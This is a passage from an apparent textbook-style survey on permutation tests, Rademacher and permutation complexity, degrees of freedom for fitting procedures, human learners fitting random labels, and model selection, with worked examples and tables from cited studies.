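The choice of shuffles matters more. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four independent numbers drawn from the same distribution, where the statistic is the sum of the first two. The test compares the original order with only two others, both of which swap the first pair with the last pair, so the statistic for each is the sum of the last two numbers. Half the time this is smaller than the original sum, and p is then 1/3. A valid p-value would be that low at most a third of the time.

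Adding the order that swaps the numbers within each pair solves the problem, because the lowest possible p-value becomes 2/4. The four orders now form a *group*, which means that applying one after another always gives one of the four. Drawing at random from all possible orders also avoids the problem, because the full set of orders is a group too.

Pairing each shuffle with its reverse is a standard way to make an average less noisy, and it doesn't bias an estimate of permutation complexity, but Ramdas and colleagues show that it can make a p-value invalid. If the statistic is the sum of the first and last of ten numbers, one shuffle and its reverse give p = 1/3 about 49% of the time under the null hypothesis, when a valid p-value would be that low at most a third of the time.

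Exchangeability can also fail when cases depend on one another, as several images from one patient do. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) therefore shuffles labels between whole patients or specimens.

### The average and the rank

The two methods can use the same shuffles. For example, suppose ten cases lie on a line, five with each label, and H is the set of two-sided thresholds. The labels can be arranged in 252 ways. The table shows how well the best threshold fits these arrangements. Each row also gives the p-value the real labels would get if they fell in that row and we compared them with all 252 arrangements.

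| Mistakes by the best threshold | Best correlation | Number of orders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 18 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 130 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 32 | 1 |

The permutation complexity is the average best correlation over all the orders, which is 0.46. It is the same whichever row the real labels belong to, but the p-value depends on the row.

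A few dozen shuffles usually give a good estimate of the average, but a small p-value requires more. The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one shuffle, 0.05 with 19, and 0.001 with 999.

Unequal numbers of the two labels distort permutation complexity but not the significance test. If H contains only the two constant rules, every shuffle gives the same best fit as the real labels, so p is 1. This is correct because constant rules can't reveal a relationship between inputs and labels.

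The test can also detect a relationship with far less data than a useful bound on true error requires. With one-sided thresholds on 100 cases, 50 with each label, p is 0.034 if the best threshold gets 63 cases right. The bound for this class adds 0.56 to the training error, so even if the threshold got all 100 right, the bound would be 0.56, which is above the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing.

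A permutation test supports a weaker conclusion than a complexity estimate does. A small p-value is evidence that labels and cases are related, but it doesn't show how accurate a rule is. Suppose 10,000 cases are split evenly between two labels, and a rule fixed in advance predicts each label equally often and gets 5,200 cases right. Only about one shuffle of the labels in 30,000 would do as well, yet the rule is wrong 48% of the time. A large p-value doesn't show that a rule is bad either. With four cases, two of each label, a two-sided threshold can't get a p-value below 1/3, even if it would label every future case correctly.

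### Brain scans with 300,000 measurements

In *Permutation Tests for Classification* (2003), Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko used the test on medical data, where researchers often have thousands of measurements for each of a few dozen people. With so many measurements, training error is always zero, and the bounds on true error are far too loose to help. Every shuffle would tie with the real labels if training error were the statistic, so they used the error on separate test cases. Even a class that can fit any labels could then get a small p-value.

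The main example from Mukherjee and colleagues compares 50 patients with dementia of the Alzheimer type and 50 healthy people of similar age. Brain scans gave more than 300,000 measurements of cortical thickness for each person. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine, which fits a flat boundary with the widest possible margin between two groups, to tell patients from healthy people. They estimated its error from 1,000 random divisions into training and test cases, and computed the p-value from 10,000 shuffles of the training labels.

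With 50 training cases, the size of the test set made almost no difference to the estimated error but a large difference to p:

| Test cases | Estimated error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The rule recognised dementia no better in the last row than in the first, but a low error rate is harder to get by luck on a larger test set. Someone guessing by coin toss gets at most 3 of 10 cases wrong 17% of the time, but at most 12 of 40 wrong less than 1% of the time.

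With only 100 people, each person used for testing is one fewer for training. Mukherjee and colleagues tested on everyone left over from training. As the training set grew, p first fell because the rule improved, then rose because the test set was getting too small. The lowest value was 0.02, with 50 people in each set.

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran the test on eight other data sets. In one, which used gene measurements to distinguish two types of leukaemia, eight training cases gave a p-value of 0.02 and an error of 0.15. The dementia study had the same p-value but nearly twice the error. Predicting whether breast cancer would spread gave a p-value of 0.15 and an error of 0.39. They thought more data might make this result significant, but that the error would still be too high for diagnosis.

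Their procedure leaves out the added 1. This hardly affects a p-value of 0.03 with 10,000 shuffles, but they report a p-value of one in a million for telling tumours from normal tissue. With the added 1, 10,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below about one in 10,000.

### The link to random signs

Mukherjee and colleagues also analysed how well a class can fit shuffled labels. Let q be the share of the less common label in the sample, and suppose H contains the rule that always predicts the more common one. That rule has an error of q after every shuffle. If the best rule in H improves on it by G, its error is q − G, which gives

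permutation complexity = 1 − 2q + 2 × (average of G).

The 1 − 2q part of the complexity comes from the imbalance between the labels, and the rest comes from having other rules to choose from. If the class contains only the two constant rules, G is 0, so all of the complexity comes from the imbalance.

To write G as a signed sum, give each case the sign +1 if its shuffled label is the less common one and −1 otherwise. Now switch a rule's prediction for a case from the more common label to the less common one. This removes a mistake if the sign is +1 and adds one if it is −1. G is therefore the largest value, over all rules in H, of

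(1/n) × the sum of the signs of the cases to which the rule gives the less common label.

This resembles a *Rademacher process*, the collection of signed sums from applying one set of fair random signs to every rule in a class. But the signs here depend on one another, and they are more likely to be −1 than +1 when the labels are unbalanced. Mukherjee and colleagues first replace them with independent signs that have the same bias, and bound the effect of the change. They then subtract a second, independent set of signs. The differences are symmetric around zero, so the usual methods for Rademacher processes apply.

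If H has VC dimension V, G is at most of order √(V ln n/n), plus terms that don't depend on V. With unbalanced labels, the part that depends on V can shrink much faster, roughly like V/n, because each case switched to the less common label adds 1 − 2q mistakes on average, so a rule that switches many cases is unlikely to gain from it.

As the sample grows, the best error on shuffled labels therefore approaches q, while the error from empirical risk minimisation on the real labels approaches the lowest true error in H. If that lowest error is clearly below q, the two errors eventually differ. Mukherjee and colleagues use held-out cases in their test, so they also prove a similar result for leave-one-out cross-validation, but only on average. They add that these bounds would need far more data than such studies can collect, so the theory explains why the test works but does not replace it.

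### Testing the best of many hypotheses

Suppose 20 gene profiles come from two classes of ten. A cut on one particular gene separates the classes perfectly in only 2 of the 184,756 possible orders of the labels, so a perfect split has a p-value of about 0.00001. But if there are 6,000 genes and their values are all independent random numbers, the chance that at least one gene splits the classes perfectly is about 6%. Reporting only the best gene and its own p-value therefore greatly overstates the evidence.

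The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of genes, which gives 0.065. This is about right for independent genes, but much too strict when many genes carry the same information. If the 6,000 genes were all copies of one gene, there would be only one test, and the p-value would need no correction.

The *maximum-statistic method, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed in a 1993 book on resampling*, automatically accounts for such overlaps. After each shuffle, we compute the statistic for every gene and record only the largest. A gene's adjusted p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is now the number of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as high as that gene's statistic with the real labels. If the labels are unrelated to the genes, the chance that any gene gets an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Each shuffle applies to all the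 genes at once, so copies of a gene always give the same statistic and don't raise the maximum.

If we replace genes with the rules in H and use correlation with the labels as the statistic, the largest value in each shuffle is the best correlation that any rule in H achieves with the shuffled labels. The permutation complexity is the average of this value over shuffles, while the test uses the upper end of its distribution.

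The permutation test only works if we repeat the whole search in every shuffle. If we pick the best gene with the real labels and then shuffle the labels for that gene alone, we compare the best of 6,000 scores with scores that involved no selection. In Simon's microarray simulation, choosing genes before cross-validation produced misleadingly low error rates for the same reason.

Rudkin and Rudkin (2026), in *A Multiscale Ball Test for Conditional Mean Independence*, apply the principle to a search over distances. They test whether the average of a numerical outcome depends on a set of predictors by comparing local averages with the overall average. Because the best neighbourhood size is unknown, they try up to 71 sizes, keep the largest statistic, and repeat the entire search for every random draw. For independent data they use random signs, because shuffling can give false positives if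 the predictors affect the outcome's spread but not its average. Shuffling ±1 labels avoids this problem, because their average determines their whole distribution.

Financial forecasts need another variation, because consecutive days or months are usually related and so aren't exchangeable. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) uses an old newsletter scam to illustrate the danger of searching. Each week, the sender tells half the recipients that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct forecast. After ten weeks, about one in a thousand of the original recipients has seen ten correct predictions in a row.

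White's null hypothesis is that the best model in a search is no better than a benchmark, such as holding the shares. In the bootstrap version of the test, we build artificial histories from random blocks of consecutive periods, which preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring periods. For each model, we take its average advantage over the benchmark in the artificial history and subtract its average advantage in the real one. This simulates a world in which every model is as good as the benchmark. We record the largest difference across all models, repeat this for many artificial histories, and compare the best real advantage with these maxima. The resulting p-value is only approximately valid, unlike one from shuffling exchangeable data, but the error shrinks to zero as the history gets longer.

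In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the method to 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones Industrial Average. They expanded a set of 26 trading rules from an earlier study so that the test would cover the full range of rules from which the successful ones came.

### Shuffling the measurements instead

Another permutation test keeps the labels fixed and shuffles each measurement separately among cases with the same label. Its null hypothesis is that the measurements are independent of one another within each class.

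Suppose two genes are either both active or both inactive in aggressive tumours, while exactly one of them is active in mild tumours. Suppose also that each gene is active in half the tumours of each kind. Then neither gene alone helps tell the kinds apart, but a rule that compares the two is always right. Shuffling each gene's values separately among tumours of the same kind preserves the single-gene patterns but breaks the connection between the genes, so the comparison rule's error rises from 0 to about one half. A classifier that does just as well after such shuffling isn't benefiting from combinations of measurements, and a simpler class may be enough.

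### Cheaper tests

Some statistics compare every pair of data points, which makes thousands of shuffles slow. In *Cheap Permutation Testing* (2025), Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey divide the data into equal bins and shuffle whole bins. They add up the comparisons between each pair of bins once and reuse the totals in every shuffle. For 10,000 points and 1,000 shuffles, using 100 bins reduces the work after the initial calculation from about 100 billion operations to about 10 million. The false-positive rate stays exact, and they prove that the test detects real differences almost as well as the full version.

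If the statistic requires a search of H, we have to repeat that search for every shuffle even with binning, because the best rule can change each time. Stopping early reduces the number of searches. If we plan 999 shuffles and want a p-value of at most 0.05, we can stop as soon as 50 shuffles have done at least as well as the real labels. When half of all shuffles do that well, we need only about 100 searches.

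## Can the same method measure a fitting procedure or a person?

To compute R̂(H), we have to know the hypothesis class H and find its best rule for each set of labels. Often we can do neither. A program may choose predictors, grow several decision trees from them and average the results, and nobody can list the rules it could produce. A neural network's class contains rules that its training method would never reach. Nobody knows which rules people choose from.

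We can still give the program or the person random labels and see how well the predictions match them, as researchers do with neural networks. The result describes the procedure, meaning everything that turns the data into predictions, and not the whole class, so the bound for classes doesn't automatically apply.

Suppose a program receives 100 labelled cases. If more than 80 of the labels are +1, it memorises the sample and answers −1 to every other case. Otherwise it always answers +1. Random labels almost never include more than 80 +1s, so the program's average correlation with them is practically 0. But if 90% of the real labels are +1, its training error is 0 and its true error is 0.9. The class of all rules this program could produce is very complex, but the program almost never produces the memorising ones when the labels are random. A low correlation with random labels is therefore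 only reassuring if the procedure treats random and real labels in much the same way.

### How each observation affects its own prediction

Statisticians were measuring procedures before anyone used Rademacher complexity as an estimate. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, studied how much the error on the training data understates the error on new data. The simplest version concerns numerical predictions and squared error. Each observation yᵢ is a fixed true value plus random noise with variance σ² (here σ² is a variance and has nothing to do with random signs). The procedure turns the observations into fitted values ŷᵢ. Its *optimism* is the average squared error on fresh measurements of the same cases, minus the average squared error on the original observations. Efron's identity is

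average optimism = (2/n) Σᵢ cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. To derive the identity, let yᵢ′ be a fresh measurement of case i. Then

(yᵢ′ − ŷᵢ)² − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = yᵢ′² − yᵢ² + 2ŷᵢyᵢ − 2ŷᵢyᵢ′.

The first two terms cancel on average because both measurements have the same distribution. The fresh measurement is independent of the fit, so the average of ŷᵢyᵢ′ is the average of ŷᵢ times the average of yᵢ. The remaining terms therefore average to twice the covariance of ŷᵢ and yᵢ.

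This equation is exact for any procedure. A procedure that ignores the data has zero optimism. One that repeats each observation has a covariance of σ² for every case, so its optimism is 2σ². Its training error is 0, and its average error on fresh measurements is 2σ² because both the old and the new measurement contain noise.

With ±1 labels and the share of mistakes as the error, the same algebra gives an average gap of half the average covariance. If the labels are coin tosses, each has mean 0, so the average covariance equals the average correlation. For empirical risk minimisation, the average gap is therefore R̂(H)/2, as we found earlier. With real labels, the covariance depends on the unknown source, so we have to estimate it.

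Efron's example was a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. He used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict from the distance whether each kick would succeed. The training error was 0.31, and the estimated optimism was only 0.012. When he fitted the same model to a random 20 of the kicks, the training error was 0.40 and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066.

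The estimate describes a procedure's average behaviour, which may differ from its behaviour on the sample in hand. Efron simulated 100 samples of 20 cases, in which the optimism averaged 0.088. His formula was nearly unbiased, and cross-validation's estimates varied more than four times as much. But across the samples, the formula's estimates had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism, so they tended to be high when the actual optimism was low.

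### Ten predictors and 100 points

We can calculate the expected optimism exactly for least squares with p predictors and no intercept. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of the observations, ŷᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼyⱼ, where the weights depend only on the predictors. If the noise is uncorrelated between cases, only the yᵢ term in this sum contributes to the covariance between yᵢ and ŷᵢ, which is σ²Pᵢᵢ. The weights Pᵢᵢ add up to p if no predictor is a linear combination of the others, so the expected optimism is 2pσ²/n. With 10 predictors and 100 points, this is 0.20σ².

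The simplest example has one predictor that equals 1 for every case. Every fitted value is then the average of the 100 observations. Each observation has a weight of 1/100 in its own prediction, and these 100 weights add up to 1.

If the observations are replaced with random signs, the share of their variation that the fit explains is (1/n) Σᵢ ŷᵢ². For least squares, this equals 1/n times the sum of Pᵢⱼ × (sign of case i) × (sign of case j) over all i and j. The product of the signs of two different cases averages 0, and a sign times itself is 1. On average, only the weights Pᵢᵢ remain, so the fit explains p/n of the variation, or 0.10 in the example. Someone who had never seen the program's code could work out from this that it fits ten parameters.

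The figure of 0.10 is on a squared scale, so it isn't directly comparable to R̂(H). If we rescale the linear functions to have an average square of 1, the best correlation with the signs is the square root of the explained share, or about 0.31.

*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) uses the general definition of a procedure's *degrees of freedom*, the sum of the covariances divided by σ². For least squares, this equals p. For any procedure, the average optimism is 2σ²/n times the degrees of freedom.

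All this applies to fresh measurements of the same cases, and new cases are slightly harder to predict. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) quotes a formula for normally distributed data that raises the optimism in the example from 0.200σ² to 0.212σ². It also estimates degrees of freedom by generating artificial responses from a fitted model and refitting the model to them. For a logistic regression with 17 parameters and 200 transplant patients, the estimates averaged 23. Outside least squares, the number of parameters is therefore only an approximation to the degrees of freedom, even when the procedure doesn't choose between predictors.

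### The cost of choosing predictors

Suppose we have 100 observations of pure noise with variance 1, and 100 useless predictors that don't overlap. Each predictor explains some of the noise by chance. The amounts are the squares of independent draws from a standard bell curve, so each averages 1, and together they account for all the variation.

Ten predictors chosen in advance explain 10 of the 100 units on average. If we choose the ten that fit best, they explain the sum of the ten largest squares, which averages about 43. Since the observations average 0, this average is also the sum of the covariances. The final model therefore has ten coefficients but about 43 degrees of freedom, and its optimism is 0.86 instead of 0.20. Tibshirani credits this formula to Ye, who published it in 1998.

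Tibshirani also analyses a version that adds a fixed penalty for each predictor, so the number it selects varies. When it selects ten on average, it has about 44 degrees of freedom. He calls the extra 34 the *search degrees of freedom*. They fall to zero when the procedure selects all the predictors or none, and peak at nearly 50 when it selects about 32.

Some procedures can search for predictors with no net increase in degrees of freedom. The lasso is a form of regression that chooses predictors and shrinks their coefficients towards zero. Its degrees of freedom equal the average number of predictors it chooses, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. In a simulation with 20 observations and 10 predictors, the lasso followed this rule, while choosing the best subset used about 9 degrees of freedom to select slightly under 3 predictors.

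Unlike R̂(H), the number of degrees of freedom that a search adds also depends on the real pattern in the data. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* considers 100 predictors, of which ten have coefficients eight times the standard deviation of the noise. A procedure that picks ten always finds the same ten, so the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. If the procedure picks five on average, it can choose among many equally good sets, and the search adds more than 30.

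If all 100 predictors are that strong and the procedure picks 50, it has well over 300 degrees of freedom, whereas a procedure that repeated all 100 observations would have only 100. The number is so high because a slight change in the data can decide whether a strong predictor contributes its full effect or nothing. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013) gives other examples in which the number exceeds the size of the largest model or falls as the model becomes more complex, and argues that statisticians are wrong to treat degrees of freedom as another name for complexity. Although degrees of freedom aren't a count of parameters, they still determine the optimism exactly.

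### Adding noise to the responses

For most procedures, no formula gives the covariances. Ye's *generalised degrees of freedom* replace them with sensitivities, which measure how much each fitted value moves when its own observation moves. With normally distributed noise, the two definitions agree. Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, describes the computation:

1. Add a small random number from a bell curve to every response.
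2. Rerun the whole procedure, including any choice of predictors, and record the fitted values.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2, for example 50 times.
4. For each case, fit a straight line that predicts the fitted value from the altered response, and note its slope.
5. Add up the slopes.

For least squares, the slopes estimate the weights Pᵢᵢ, so their total is close to p. A procedure that returns each observation as its own fitted value has a slope of 1 for each case, so the total is n.

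Elder tried the method on 100 noisy points from a surface with five flat steps, which a decision tree with four splits can fit perfectly. The added noise had half the standard deviation of the noise already in the data, a common rule of thumb. For linear regression, the result closely matched the number of terms. Trees used several degrees of freedom for each split that they were allowed:

| | Two real inputs | Eight random inputs added |
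|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 3.67 | 4.96 |
| Average of five trees | 3.05 | 4.15 |

The averaged trees came from *bagging*, which fits each tree to a random resample of the data. Their average looks more complicated than any one tree, but it responds less to changes in the data. Elder uses this to explain why combining models often improves predictions, even though we might expect the combination to overfit.

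The second column shows the effect of having more inputs to search. A reader who saw only a final tree using the two real inputs wouldn't know that the program had considered eight others. Elder mentions that the winning model in a 2001 data-mining competition used three variables, which the program had chosen from 140,000 candidates with only 2,000 cases.

Since the method only requires rerunning a program, it also works on black-box models. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, apply it to models such as random forests, which average many trees. The method can also correct the number of degrees of freedom that a fitting procedure assumes. MARS, which fits curves from many short pieces, relies on an assumed number when choosing how many pieces to use. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) finds that the final fit may use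 a different number, and that correcting the mismatch improves the fit in simulations and on two real data sets.

The size of the added noise matters when a procedure makes abrupt choices. If the noise is very small, the program picks different predictors in few of the 50 runs, but each change is large compared with the noise, so the estimate is unstable. If the noise is large, we measure how the procedure would behave on much noisier data.

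### Shuffling the responses

Tibshirani and Knight (1999), in *The Covariance Inflation Criterion for Adaptive Model Selection*, use shuffled responses instead. Their method estimates the covariance in Efron's identity as follows:

1. Shuffle the responses among the cases.
2. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled data.
3. Record each case's shuffled response and its new fitted value.
4. Repeat, and compute the covariance between the two for each case.
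5. Average the covariances over the cases, and use the result to adjust the training error.

Efron's identity implies that adding twice the average covariance is the right adjustment when the responses are unrelated to the predictors. Tibshirani and Knight propose the criterion for procedures such as stepwise regression, trees and neural networks, and derive from it a measure of the effective number of parameters.

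Shuffling the responses doesn't change their average, so a procedure that predicts this average for every case has a covariance of 0. Under independent noise, the same procedure has one degree of freedom. The difference is small for large samples.

A real pattern causes a bigger problem. In *Resampling-based information criteria for best-subset regression*, Reiss, Huang and colleagues (2012) report that the criterion works well when the predictors are useless, but that Tibshirani and Knight acknowledge a bias when the predictors are useful. One reason is that shuffling turns the pattern into extra noise. If half the variance in the responses comes from a real pattern, an uncorrected penalty for ordinary regression is about twice as large as it should be.

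Shuffling the responses also changes the search for predictors. With ten strong predictors among 100, choosing ten uses about 10 degrees of freedom on the real responses. After a shuffle, the strong predictors usually no longer stand out, and choosing ten uses closer to 43. Ye's method avoids this by adding a little noise to the real responses, which keeps most of the pattern. Reiss and colleagues keep each response with its own predictors and resample whole cases, repeating the choice of predictors each time.

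### Giving random labels to people

In *Human Rademacher Complexity*, Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009) used random labels to measure how easily people find rules in noise. Eighty undergraduates each studied a printed sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items. The items were either computer-generated shapes, which ranged from spiky to smooth, or English words with strong positive or negative associations. Ten students studied each combination of item type and sample size. Each item had a random label, A or B, but the students didn't know the labels were random.

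After three minutes the experimenters took the sheet away, and the students did ten sums so that they couldn't keep the items in mind. They then received the same items without labels, in a different order, and had to sort them into A and B using what they had learned. Nobody told them the items were the same.

Each student's answers take the place of the best rule in the class. Zhu and colleagues double the correlation, so the table halves their numbers. They also take its absolute value, so someone who guesses still gets a positive score, which the table includes. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which 40 other students learned real categories from 5 or 40 items and then classified 100 new ones. The bound is the halved complexity plus a term for 95% confidence.

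| Material | Items | Complexity | Score from guessing | Average gap on real tasks | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 40 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Words | 40 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Shapes | 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 1.35 |
| Words | 5 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.43 |

With five items, the students reproduced more than 90% of the random labels on average. In interviews, nine out of ten offered a rule for the labels, such as whether a shape faced downwards or a word contained the letter T. With 40 items, about half the students thought the labels were random. The score for 40 shapes was close enough to chance that ten students who had learned nothing could easily have produced it. Students scored significantly higher with words than with shapes for 10, 20 and 40 items.

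The real tasks were to tell spiky shapes from smooth ones, middling shapes from extreme ones, positive words from negative ones, and short words from long ones. Overfitting increased with measured complexity, most clearly for word length. All five students who saw five words labelled by length reproduced the labels perfectly but got 51% of new words wrong on average. One of them had decided the category was things you can go inside.

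Zhu and colleagues also report that the bound on true error held for all 40 students, but it couldn't have failed for the 20 who saw five items, because their bound was above 1. The link between complexity and overfitting is also less certain than it appears from the table, since smaller samples tend to produce larger gaps regardless of complexity. At both sample sizes the gap was larger for words, but each figure comes from only ten people, and the word tasks may have been harder.

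### Memory, effort and strategy

To interpret the scores as the complexity of a class, Zhu and colleagues assume that everyone has the same set of possible rules and uses the best one available. The second assumption fails if a student finds a good rule but forgets it, or takes part for course credit and doesn't try hard. The measured complexity is then too low.

Some students didn't use a rule. One memorised five words by inventing a story about a queen sitting in a meadow before someone threw a grenade. B stood for "before", and A for what came after. The story reproduces the labels but gives no obvious way to classify a new word.

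Zhu and colleagues reply that both memory and learning are part of the system they want to measure. They add that the students could describe their rules, and that words and shapes gave different results although the number of items to remember was the same. The last argument is weak, because familiar words are easier to remember than unfamiliar shapes, so a pure memory test could produce the same difference. A better way to separate memory from learning would be to have someone else apply the students' stated rules to the same items and compare the resulting labels with those the students reproduced.

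Motivation can cause a more realistic version of the problem described at the start of this section. A student who concludes that the labels are random may stop looking for rules, then search much harder when the labels seem to make sense. An estimate based on random labels would then be too low for how much that student can overfit. Zhu and colleagues accept that instructions, motivation and study time affect the results, and suggest including them in the definition of complexity. The estimate would then describe a person in a particular situation, and it might change if that person had three more minutes to study the sheet.

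Later work has also used the limits of human learners to decide how to teach them. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), Patil, Kopeć and Zhu had a computer choose training examples for people. People learned best when the computer's model of the learner had limited capacity. The examples it chose were idealised, so the categories looked tidier than in the full data.

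## Does the estimate choose better models than the alternatives?

A learner often has several classes to choose from, such as decision trees with up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 leaves. When each class contains the one before it, the lowest training error can only fall as the classes grow, so it never counts against the largest class. *Structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, adds a penalty for each class's flexibility and picks the class with the smallest sum. The first penalties used the VC dimension, but R̂(H) can take its place. Here is an invented example:

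| Class | Lowest training error | Complexity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | **0.27** |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The learner picks class 2, then the rule in that class with the lowest training error. The table leaves out the confidence term because it is the same for every class. With 100 cases, it would add 0.41 to each sum. The sums would then be nearly worthless as guarantees, but their order would stay the same, so a bound can be useful for choosing a rule even when it is far too loose to certify one.

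### A choice is as good as the error estimate behind it

Bartlett and colleagues proved a general result about such choices. Suppose we have an estimate of the true error of the rule picked from each class, and the chance that the estimate is too low by more than ε is at most c·exp(−2mε²). Here c and m are constants that describe how reliable the estimate is. The penalty for class number k is the estimate minus the training error, plus √(ln k/m). Then

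average true error of the final rule ≤ min over k of (lowest true error in class k + average penalty of class k) + √(ln(ce)/(2m)),

where e is 2.718.

The term √(ln k/m) corrects for the search among classes. Each class adds another chance that an estimate is too low, and this term shrinks the chance for class k by a factor of k², so the chances add up to less than 2c·exp(−2mε²), however many classes there are. The rest of the proof compares the final rule with the best rule in any one class k. The final rule has the smallest sum, so its sum is at most that of class k. The lowest training error in class k is at most the training error of its best rule, which on average equals that rule's true error.

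The result covers any estimate, so different methods can be compared by their values of m. For an error rate on held-out cases, m is the number of those cases. For training error plus R̂(H), m is n/9, and for training error plus maximal discrepancy, it is n/21. So with 10,000 cases, random signs give about as strong a guarantee against an underestimate as a test on 1,111 held-out cases.

A held-out error rate is right on average, so the penalty computed from it is close to the chosen rule's real gap. R̂(H) bounds the worst gap in the class, so it usually overstates the chosen rule's gap and loosens the bound on the final rule's error by the same amount.

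### Finding 100 intervals on a line

Lozano compared three ways of choosing a class on an artificial problem. Each case is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct label changes at 99 equally spaced points, which divide that range into 100 intervals, and Lozano flipped 20% of the sample's labels at random as noise. Class number d contains every rule whose label changes at most d times. A rule misses real intervals if d is far below 99 and can fit the noise if d is far above it.

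The first method used a Rademacher penalty from a single set of tosses. The second used a penalty based on the VC dimension, (d/n)(1 + √(1 + ne/d)), where e is now the training error. The third held out 10% of the sample and chose the class whose rule made the fewest mistakes on it. Lozano tried samples of 50 to 2,000 cases in steps of 50 and averaged the true errors over ten trials.

The Rademacher penalty gave lower true errors than the VC-based penalty on samples of up to about 1,300 cases, and nearly the same errors on larger ones. It matched the hold-out up to about 900 cases and beat it on larger samples. With 1,000 cases, the Rademacher sum was smallest at about 100 label changes, and the VC-based sum at fewer.

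The problem and the VC-based formula came from *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997). Kearns and his colleagues found that the VC-based choice approaches the right number of intervals very slowly as the sample grows, and asked whether any penalty could reach that number faster without then overshooting it. In Lozano's experiment, the Rademacher penalty reached it faster and did not overshoot.

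This problem suits the method unusually well. An algorithm can find the rule with the lowest training error in time roughly proportional to n log n, so the penalty is exact for each set of tosses. No such algorithm exists for most useful classes. One of the classes also contains the correct rule, and Lozano knew that rule, so he could calculate true errors instead of estimating them.

The random signs did better here because they measured the complexity of these classes more accurately than the VC-based formula did. The penalty's ability to adapt to the source of the cases, which led Lozano to expect an advantage, can't explain this result. As with thresholds, the labellings these classes can produce depend only on the order of the cases, so if no two cases coincide, the average penalty for a class is the same for every sample of a given size.

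The hold-out was also a weak baseline. With 1,000 cases, it tests on only 100. An error rate of 0.3 measured on 100 cases has a standard deviation of 0.046, which can easily hide the difference between two similar classes. Full cross-validation tests on every case in turn and might have done better.

### Shuffled labels on real data

Magdon-Ismail and Mertsalov (2010) used shuffled labels to make the same kind of choice on real data in *A Permutation Approach to Validation*. Their estimate is the permutation complexity with the bias from unequal label counts removed. They used it to choose the number of leaves in a decision tree and to choose k for the k-nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the most common label among the k training cases closest to it.

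Magdon-Ismail restates the results as *regret*, which measures how much worse the chosen model did on held-out data than the best available one. The regrets seem to be relative, because some are too large to be differences between error rates. A regret of 0.24 would then mean 24% more mistakes. Each regret is an average over at least 10,000 random splits of the data. The table gives the regrets when each method could fit the model ten times.

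| Data set | Cases | Trees: shuffled | Trees: random signs | Neighbours: shuffled | Neighbours: random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 144 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Ionosphere | 263 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Breast cancer | 426 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Blood transfusion | 561 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Diabetes | 576 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Mammograms | 667 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
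| Diffusion | 2,665 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Abalone | 3,132 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Spam | 3,450 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Shuffling had lower regret than random signs in 27 of the 36 comparisons. With ten fits, it did no better for trees on four of the nine data sets. With 100 fits, it tied on three data sets for trees and on two for nearest neighbours. Magdon-Ismail says the advantage is largest on small data sets. This is true for trees, but with nearest neighbours the advantage was also large on the spam data, the biggest set. Extra fits usually made little difference. For trees on the breast cancer data, 100 fits lowered the regret from 0.24 to 0.23 with shuffling and from 0.37 to 0.34 with random signs.

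Magdon-Ismail also reports that shuffling outperformed leave-one-out cross-validation on real data. According to the summary of the original study, however, the error estimates were only comparable to those of cross-validation, though the method was more efficient and less prone to overfitting when choosing a model.

These results support shuffling as a practical tool more than they support the theory. Removing the bias changes the quantity, so the theorem for shuffled labels no longer applies. The nearest-neighbour method also doesn't search a fixed class for the best rule, so the experiment measures a fitting procedure rather than a hypothesis class.

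### Pruning decision trees

A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of questions about it. The class of all decision trees has infinite VC dimension, and finding the tree that best fits random labels is impractical. Kääriäinen (2004), in *Learning Small Trees and Graphs that Generalize*, avoids both problems by dividing the work into two stages:

1. Split the sample at random into a growing set and a pruning set.
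2. Grow a tree from the growing set with any method.
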